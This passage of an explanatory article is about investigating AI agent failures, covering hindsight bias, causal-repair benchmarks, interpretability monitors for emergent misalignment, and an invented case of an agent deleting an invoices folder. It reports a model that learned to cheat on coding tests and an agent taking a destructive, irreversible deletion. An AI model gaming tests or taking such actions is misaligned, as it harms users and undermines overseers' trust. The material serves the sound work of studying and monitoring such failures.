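Canale and Soulis tested four of the models both at diagnosing failures and at supervising live runs. When diagnosing a failure, a model saw the entire run, knew that the run had failed and could change any step. When supervising, it saw only the run so far and didn't know how the run would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once. The researchers also mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed. The table gives causal repair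 on the 62 failing runs, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to 7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to 14) |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a significant gap (p = 0.002, or 0.010 after correction for four comparisons). The intervals are wide, so GPT-6 Luna could have a gap almost as large as Sol's, and Claude Haiku 5.5 could be considerably better at supervising live. The experiment therefore shows that skill at diagnosis doesn't guarantee skill at prevention, but it doesn't show that models usually have one without the other.

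Live supervisors also had fewer actions to choose from, because they could intervene only before an irreversible action. This doesn't seem to explain Sol's gap. In 90% of cases, Sol's diagnosis afterwards chose a step where a live supervisor could also have acted, and these diagnoses scored 48.2. Limiting the diagnosis to steps available to live supervisors would test this directly, but Canale and Soulis leave that for later work.

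Sol detected that something was wrong, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 that were going to succeed. The problem was when and how it intervened. In 40% of the failing runs, it acted earlier than the step it named when diagnosing the same run afterwards. In 81% of them, it made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, but the agent could still make the same mistake after reading. Once Sol had seen how a run ended, it could identify which of the agent's errors had mattered and place the correction there.

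The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, because the model diagnosing a failure also saw everything that happened after the mistake. Researchers could separate the two by showing supervisors the same unfinished run and telling only half of them that it would fail, a design similar to Fischhoff's experiments with the British–Gurkha war. They could also ask each supervisor how likely a failure had seemed, since causal repair measures how well a model fixes a run, not whether it overestimates how foreseeable the failure was.

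### A repair may not reveal the original cause

A repair can work without addressing what first went wrong. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could fix the run, and so could correcting the amount at step 40. Both repairs earn credit under causal repair. In the invoice case, replacing the delete command with a request for permission would probably earn a perfect score, but it wouldn't explain why the agent had judged the folder worthless.

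In most earlier benchmarks, a person or a model labels the step where the decisive mistake happened in each failed run, and other models score a point for naming the same step. Canale and Soulis report a finding by Naagarajan and Streif (2026) that always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks of this kind. The same strategy did little better than chance on the failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

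A model could therefore get a high score on such a benchmark without reading the run. One possible reason the labels often fall on the last step is that the people and models who assign them know that the run failed, and the failure is easiest to see there. Another is that many of the recorded runs stop at the mistake. Either way, agreement with the labels is poor evidence that a model has understood a failure.

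The shortcut did much worse on ReplayRCA. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step but let it choose the action, its score fell by 17.1 points (interval 6 to 28), from 45.2 to 28.1. The last step was still the right place to intervene in some runs. When models chose that step themselves, the agent succeeded 90% of the time, often because the run was missing only one action.

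Agreement among investigators has a similar weakness. Canale and Soulis tried treating the step that most other models chose as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, on 87% of runs, but came eighth of 13 for causal repair, though the repair scores were too close together to rank the models reliably. Agreement still had some value, because repairs at the consensus step scored 48.1 on average, compared with 30.5 for repairs elsewhere. But even if several people who know how an incident ended blame the same step, a replay can still show that changing it makes no difference.

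These results all come from small models working in one simulated shop, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them, so an investigator who asks a model twice for the cause of an incident may get two different answers.

### A feature that gave an early warning

The toxic persona feature is the best-known example of an internal signal that detected a problem a behavioural test missed. Wang and colleagues found it by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers. To test its sensitivity, they then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each with a different share of bad answers.

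Models trained on subtly wrong health advice began to give misaligned answers to the 44 test questions when 25% of the training examples were bad. Models trained on insecure code did so at 75%. In both cases, the activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. A developer watching the feature would have had a reason to inspect the training data even though the behavioural test showed no problem.

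The feature was more sensitive than the test, but each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rose before the test score did during a single training run. The model trained on 5% bad data still scored zero when its training ended. Calling its raised feature an early warning depends on what happened to other models trained on more bad data. If the developer never planned to use more than 5%, the feature would have correctly detected bad data but might have been a false alarm about behaviour.

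The feature was also more active in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests than in a comparison model that hadn't. This is better evidence that the feature could give a useful warning, because the cheating model scored zero on the main test but did misbehave in ways that test didn't cover.

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify bad data without training a model on it. They strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o and checked whether the answers in each dataset became more probable. The answers became more probable in every dataset of incorrect advice and less probable in almost every dataset of correct advice. When they used this change to tell incorrect advice from correct advice, they scored 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 when averaging over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. This comes closest to a real forecast because a developer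 could make the calculation before training.

Even so, these tests were only partly prospective. The researchers chose the feature because they had already seen it rise in models they knew to be misaligned, including one trained on insecure code, so the code mixtures tested it on a familiar kind of data. The health mixtures were a somewhat harder test because they contained subtly wrong advice, while the researchers had ranked the features using obviously wrong advice. The researchers report how much the feature rose, but not how often an alarm with a threshold fixed in advance would have flagged harmless training.

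The feature would also have given little warning of the barely coherent, misaligned answers that followed training on ordinary human-written data. This was probably a different problem, as Wang and colleagues think, but a developer relying on this feature alone would have missed it. OpenAI still suggests that such methods could become a general early-warning system during training.

Later work comes closer to a proper test. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven directions related to alignment and tracked how four open models moved along them during training. They then tested their monitors on 468 checkpoints (saved snapshots) from training on three held-out datasets. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the harmless ones, outperforming monitors based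 on sparse autoencoder features. On a fourth dataset, harmless training also moved the models a long way, but the pattern across all seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training.

If only 100 of a developer's 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, monitors with these error rates would flag about 98 of them, along with 198 harmless ones. The developer could still investigate that many. It is less clear whether the error rates would hold for kinds of training that the researchers didn't include.

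*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. It also found that internal signals based on the model's gradients and changes to its weights didn't reliably coincide with the start of the misbehaviour. These signals are different from the toxic persona feature, so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues. But if small changes in the data can determine whether misalignment appears, a monitor that worked on one collection of datasets may fail on another.

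### Interpretations that can turn out to be wrong

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation of a model should lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They contrast this with most evaluations, in which researchers measure and describe what a model has already done.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model uses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this, and that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model treats doctors as men. Or it might respond to men, in which case its role in the translation would not be evidence of bias. Both interpretations fit all the training examples equally well, so studying those examples for longer won't show which is right. But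 they make different predictions about a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, so testing one such sentence could show that an interpretation is wrong.

Someone explaining an incident is in much the same position. They drew their explanation from the failed run, so it is bound to fit that run. Lee and colleagues hold that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of the four families of methods they consider yet meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive, but not reproducible, partly because the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data.

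A successful prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is right, however. In CHIVE, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits fairly well by reading transcripts, without any account of what was happening inside Gemma. A correct explanation can also fail to predict a single run if the outcome depends partly on chance, as it did for the shop agent that avoided its recorded failure in three of five attempts. The prediction then has to be about a rate. An investigator who blames the folder's name for the lost invoices could predict that the agent will delete the renamed folder in fewer than five of 50 runs. If the agent deletes it in 30, the explanation is wrong or badly incomplete, even if it fitted the original log well.

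## What reduces hindsight and outcome bias in an AI investigation?

In experiments, warning people about hindsight bias has done almost nothing to reduce it. Having them explain how events could have ended differently helps somewhat, provided they don't have to think of many explanations. Judging the evidence before learning the outcome works better, and AI companies can often arrange this for at least some reviewers. They can also rerun the model to test a prediction. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from studies of students and doctors, so the case for using them in AI investigations is largely an inference.

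### Warnings and alternative endings

In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff gave 109 volunteers 27 general-knowledge questions with the correct answers circled and asked them to respond as they would have without seeing the answers. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. In an earlier round, people who hadn't seen the answer gave "Chinese" a 13% chance, while people who had seen that it was correct thought they would have given it 32%.

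Warning volunteers about the bias did not reduce it. Some of the 109 volunteers also read a warning that described the bias, gave an example and advised them to consider how the wrong answer might have seemed right. Others read only a request to work as hard as they could. The average probability for the correct answer was 62.2% among volunteers with no extra instructions, 61.8% among those who read the request and 63.1% among those who read the warning, compared with 52.6% among people in the earlier round who hadn't seen the answers.

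In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski reported a similar failure in a mock negligence case about a flood. Among people who knew the flood had happened, 57% of those given no instructions to avoid hindsight bias found negligence, compared with 56% of those given them. A briefing on bias at the start of an AI investigation is unlikely to reduce it much by itself.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had more success by making people who had seen an experiment's result explain how it could have come out the opposite way. Their participants read about the designs of scientific experiments, and some saw a result while others only imagined it. Those who saw it found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. Explaining the opposite result shrank this difference but did not eliminate it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of their first experiment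 with 608 people and an average effect of d = 0.40. This supports the existence of the bias but does not test the remedy again.

Arkes and colleagues (1988) tried something similar with neuropsychologists, who read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, was correct. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Roese and Vohs report that this too reduced the bias without eliminating it. In his warning, Fischhoff had also recommended thinking about the other answer, but nobody had to write anything down, which may be why the warning didn't work.

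Asking for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students an account of the British–Gurkha war. Students who didn't know the winner gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of victory on average, and students who knew that side had won gave it 58%. Other students also knew the winner but first had to list ways the other side could have won. Those asked for two gave an average estimate of 54%, but those asked for ten gave 68%, so trying to list ten doubled the bias from 10 percentage points to 20. The students asked for ten listed nearly nine on average, but they found it hard and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the other side had never had much chance.

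This experiment gives stronger evidence that listing ten alternatives increases bias than that listing two reduces it. With only about 20 students in each group, the 54% did not differ significantly from the 48% or the 58%. The evidence for listing a few alternatives comes mainly from the other studies, and Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three.

A feeling of effort seems to be enough to increase hindsight bias. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely than people who didn't. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, trying to list 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently increased people's bias, unless they put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge. Someone who can't think of another reason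 for a language model's behaviour has good reason to put that difficulty down to lack of knowledge too, because nobody knows very well how these models work.

All these experiments concern hindsight bias, and there is less evidence on how to reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students showed outcome bias despite their good intentions. In the study by van Sassen and colleagues, a second look did not change the marks that supervisors gave.

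### Judging before learning the ending

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't be biased by it. Plaum and colleagues gave Dutch doctors a case of abdominal pain, and approval of the care was nearly twice as high when the case left out the outcome as when it ended badly. Warnings about the bias have never made nearly as big a difference.

Reviewers can also make one judgment before learning the outcome and another after. Hadjioannou and colleagues did this with their small groups of doctors to see how learning the outcome changed their judgments. Doctors who learned that nothing bad had happened viewed the original plan for the patient far more favourably. Doctors whose expectations were wrong became less sure of the plans they had favoured themselves. This small study had no comparison group that knew the outcome from the start, but it illustrates why a reviewer's first judgment is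 worth keeping.

Fischhoff's essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* mentions that Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, was determined not to know about later events while working on each period of Lee's life. This method has a limit, because Freeman must have known that Lee surrendered at Appomattox. Investigators of a widely reported AI failure would also know the outcome before they began.

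The essay also gives reasons to doubt two common substitutes for withholding the outcome. Independent teams often share the same misconceptions, and a devil's advocate tends to give in to the group or lose its goodwill. Two teams at an AI company could easily agree just because both know how an incident ended.

### Reading failed and uneventful runs together

An AI company can hide the failed run among others. Suppose in the invented invoice case, a colleague collects logs from the failed run and 19 other clean-up jobs in which the agent harmlessly deleted a folder. The colleague cuts each log just before the delete command, removes customers' names and shuffles the logs. Reviewers who haven't heard about the invoices then rate how reasonable each deletion would be, estimate the chance of a loss and mark any lines that worry them.

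This protects the reviewers from hindsight and outcome bias, and it shows which warning signs were unusual. If they mark "the contents look like leftovers" in 15 of the 20 logs, the company learns little from that line about why this job went wrong. If they all single out the failed run, something in it may have been a real warning.

However, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose all five reviewers dislike an agent deleting a folder without opening it, and only one log shows this. All five will choose that log, and even if the habit has nothing to do with losses, there is a one in 20 chance that the log is the failed one. Adding failed runs would help more than adding reviewers.

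The procedure takes time because each reviewer reads 20 logs instead of one, and somebody has to prepare them. The company must also have kept logs of jobs in which nothing went wrong. In a small company, the hardest part may be finding a competent reviewer who hasn't already heard what happened. A language model could do some of the reading, provided that neither its instructions nor its training data reveal the outcome.

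After the reviewers have given their ratings, they should learn the outcome and be able to add comments without changing what they wrote. A bad result is sometimes fair evidence about a decision, and reviewers may notice something useful once they know what to look for. The medical experiments support withholding the outcome. Doing so when reviewing transcripts, and mixing in control runs, would extend that work to a new setting.

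### Writing down causes and predictions first

Investigators can explain an experiment's result after the fact just as easily as they can explain the original failure. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis on B.D., a supposed psychic who succeeded largely because he never specified in advance which result would count as surprising. Some coincidence is much more likely than any particular one. An investigator who changes ten things about a prompt and then reports the one that seemed to matter has also had ten chances to find a coincidence.

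The remedy is to write down the candidate causes, the planned test and the expected numbers before running anything. In the invoice case, most people would suspect the folder's name, "archive_old". The investigator also considers that no program had opened the folder for a year, which the agent could see from the dates in the folder listing. To test both ideas, the investigator edits the listing and restarts the agent from that point, 50 times for each version. This is the resulting record, with invented numbers:

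| Entry | Written | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Before the runs | The agent deleted the folder mainly because of its name. |
| Rival hypothesis | Before the runs | The agent deleted it mainly because of the old date. |
| Test | Before the runs | Run the agent with the original listing, with the folder renamed "invoices", and with the date changed to yesterday. |
| Prediction | Before the runs | Original: at least 25 deletions in 50 runs. New name: at most 5. New date: at least 25. |
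| Evidence against the hypothesis | Before the runs | More than 15 deletions with the new name. |
| Result | After the runs | Original: 31 deletions. New name: 24. New date: 6. |
| Revised conclusion | After the runs | The name was not the main cause. Changing the date greatly reduced deletions, for reasons still unknown. The name may have had a small effect or none. |

The written prediction of at most five deletions makes it hard to present a result of 24 as a success. Without it, the investigator could have pointed out that 24 is less than 31 and concluded that the name had contributed, even though a gap of seven or more would appear about one time in five if the name made no difference.

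Writing the record takes a few minutes, and the cost of the 150 runs depends on the model's price. The method draws on statistics and on Slovic and Fischhoff's finding that results look less surprising once people have seen them. It can miss candidates because the investigator who lists them knows about the invoices. The reviewers who read the shuffled logs could also suggest candidates.

### Testing a feature on other incidents

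Suppose the company also looks at the model's activations in the failed run, and finds that a feature labelled "disregard for consequences" was strongly active just before the delete command. An investigator with enough features to choose from will almost certainly find one that fits the failure. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* compares such an explanation to a suit fitted to one person in one pose, which may not fit anyone else, or even the same person after they breathe out.

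The remedy is to test the explanation on new cases. According to the essay, researchers seldom do this, and often can't for technical or ethical reasons.

The company in the invented case can test its explanation on other incidents, if it has any. A search of its 199 other servers turns up two more folders that the agent should not have deleted. Before reading those logs, the investigator decides which feature to measure, what threshold to use and which part of the log to measure. The investigator predicts that the feature will exceed the threshold in both incidents and in no more than two of 20 harmless jobs. It does so in only one of the incidents and in seven of the harmless jobs. Even if it had exceeded the threshold in both incidents, that could have been chance, because a feature that does so in 35% of harmless jobs would do so in both incidents about 12% of the time by luck alone (0.35²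 ≈ 0.12).

The investigator can test the date in the same way. Changing it to yesterday stops most of the deletions in one of the new incidents but makes no difference in the other, where the agent meant to delete a different folder and typed the wrong path. The company now has a narrower, better claim than "the agent deletes old folders". It also knows that its three incidents have at least two causes, which it could not have learned from the invoice log alone.

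Rerunning the invoice job another thousand times would not replace this test, because every run would share the same instruction, folders and oddities. The reruns would only give a very precise deletion rate for that job. The main drawback of the test is that investigators have to leave some incidents unread while they try to understand the first, which is hard to justify to a customer who has lost files. Testing on new cases is a long-established safeguard against overfitting in statistics, and the same argument applies to internal features, but this doesn't show how much the test would improve incident reports.

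### Separating the transcript from the tools

An explanation that cites internal features can seem to rest on two independent kinds of evidence when the transcript had already suggested the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that investigators state what a reader could see in the transcript and what only the tools revealed. They base this on tests with AI models, in which tools for reading activations did not improve predictions made from the transcript alone.

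To make the comparison fair, the company could have one analyst read only the transcript and write down conclusions before anyone looks at the activations. The report on the invoices might then contain these two entries:

- **From the transcript:** the agent saw the folder's name and date, did not open it, and called its contents leftovers.
- **From the activations only:** a feature labelled "disregard for consequences" was active before the delete command. It was also active in seven of 20 harmless jobs.

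Without this separation, investigators could report that internal evidence confirmed the agent's carelessness, when the tools added only one weak observation. The transcript already showed that the agent failed to open the folder. It also suggested the date as a possible cause, which the reruns tested without the tools.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation can be valuable in itself. It is more valuable if the person who interprets the activations hasn't read the other analyst's conclusions, because a vague feature label is easy to interpret as support for what one already believes. This takes a few more hours of one analyst's time. Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether publishing the comparison reduces bias in investigators or their readers.

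### Keeping records from before the failure

People who know how something turned out are poor at remembering what they expected. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, volunteers gave probabilities for the answers to general-knowledge questions, spent about an hour on other tasks and then tried to recall their numbers. Those who had not seen the correct answers recalled 66% of their numbers accurately, compared with 53% for those who had. In the group that had seen the answers, 72% of the errors made people look more knowledgeable than they had been. An incident review may take place weeks after a decision, and much more is at stake than in a quiz.

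Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events, and that evaluations of their work depend partly on how accurately people remember past estimates. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* recommends returning to the original uncertainty where possible, for example by reading the information that had reached the Pearl Harbor command before 7 am on the day of the attack.

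For the invoice case, the useful records are the engineer's note, the agent's permissions, the backup settings and any test results. In her note, the engineer estimated the risk of a wrongful deletion at one in fifty. Suppose the company had also tested the agent on 300 practice jobs, and it deleted a wrong folder in three of them, or 1%. At rates of 1% to 2%, the company should have expected two to four wrongful deletions across its 200 servers, and it found three.

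These records support a more precise judgment than "we should have seen it coming". Nobody could have known that this folder on this server held seven years of invoices, but the company had good reason to expect that the agent would delete something valuable somewhere. Letting the agent work without backups was therefore a poor decision on the facts available at the time.

The company has to keep the records automatically, date them, and prevent later edits. If staff start collecting them only after a failure, they will tend to save the one email that raised concerns and overlook the hundred that were optimistic. Storage is cheap, but keeping the records creates considerable privacy and legal risks. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read an estimate such as "one in fifty" may stop writing down numbers, so the company has to treat honest estimates as a normal part of the work.

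The evidence for this procedure comes from experiments on memory. Good records can correct a false memory, but a reader who knows the outcome can still pick out one sentence among thousands that seems to predict it.

### Where the procedures fall short

Somebody has to know the outcome to choose the case. In the invoice investigation, the colleague who prepared the logs decided which jobs were similar enough to include and where to cut them. Choosing 19 tidy jobs would have made the failed one look reckless. The colleague can reduce this risk by writing down the selection rule first, then drawing jobs at random from all those that meet it. Better still, the company could review a random sample of runs every month, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

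If a company has only one incident, it can also look for near misses or build test jobs with similar features, such as an old folder whose contents matter. Neither fully substitutes for a second real failure, since people who design test jobs tend to include whatever they already think caused the first. Investigators should therefore limit their claims to the incident they studied.

Urgent repairs can't wait for any of this. The agent is still running on 199 servers, so the company should switch on backups and withdraw the agent's permission to delete files the same day. It should first save the exact model version, settings and logs, because a repair can destroy the conditions that investigators need to reproduce. It should also record the changes as precautions, because if it makes five at once and the deletions stop, people will be tempted to credit the one that fits their favourite explanation,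 although any of the five could have been responsible.

A prediction can come true without showing which mechanism caused the failure. Changing the date cut the deletions from 31 to six, which suggests that the agent treats files nobody has opened recently as unimportant. But deletions would also have fallen if the server lists the oldest folders first and the agent works down the list until it has freed enough space. The new date would then have moved "archive_old" to the bottom, where the agent seldom reached it. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often difficult to design a clean test that isolates one suspected cause, and this test would have changed both the folder's date and its position. To separate the two explanations, the investigator can write down how many deletions each one predicts, then change the date while keeping the folder at the top of the list.
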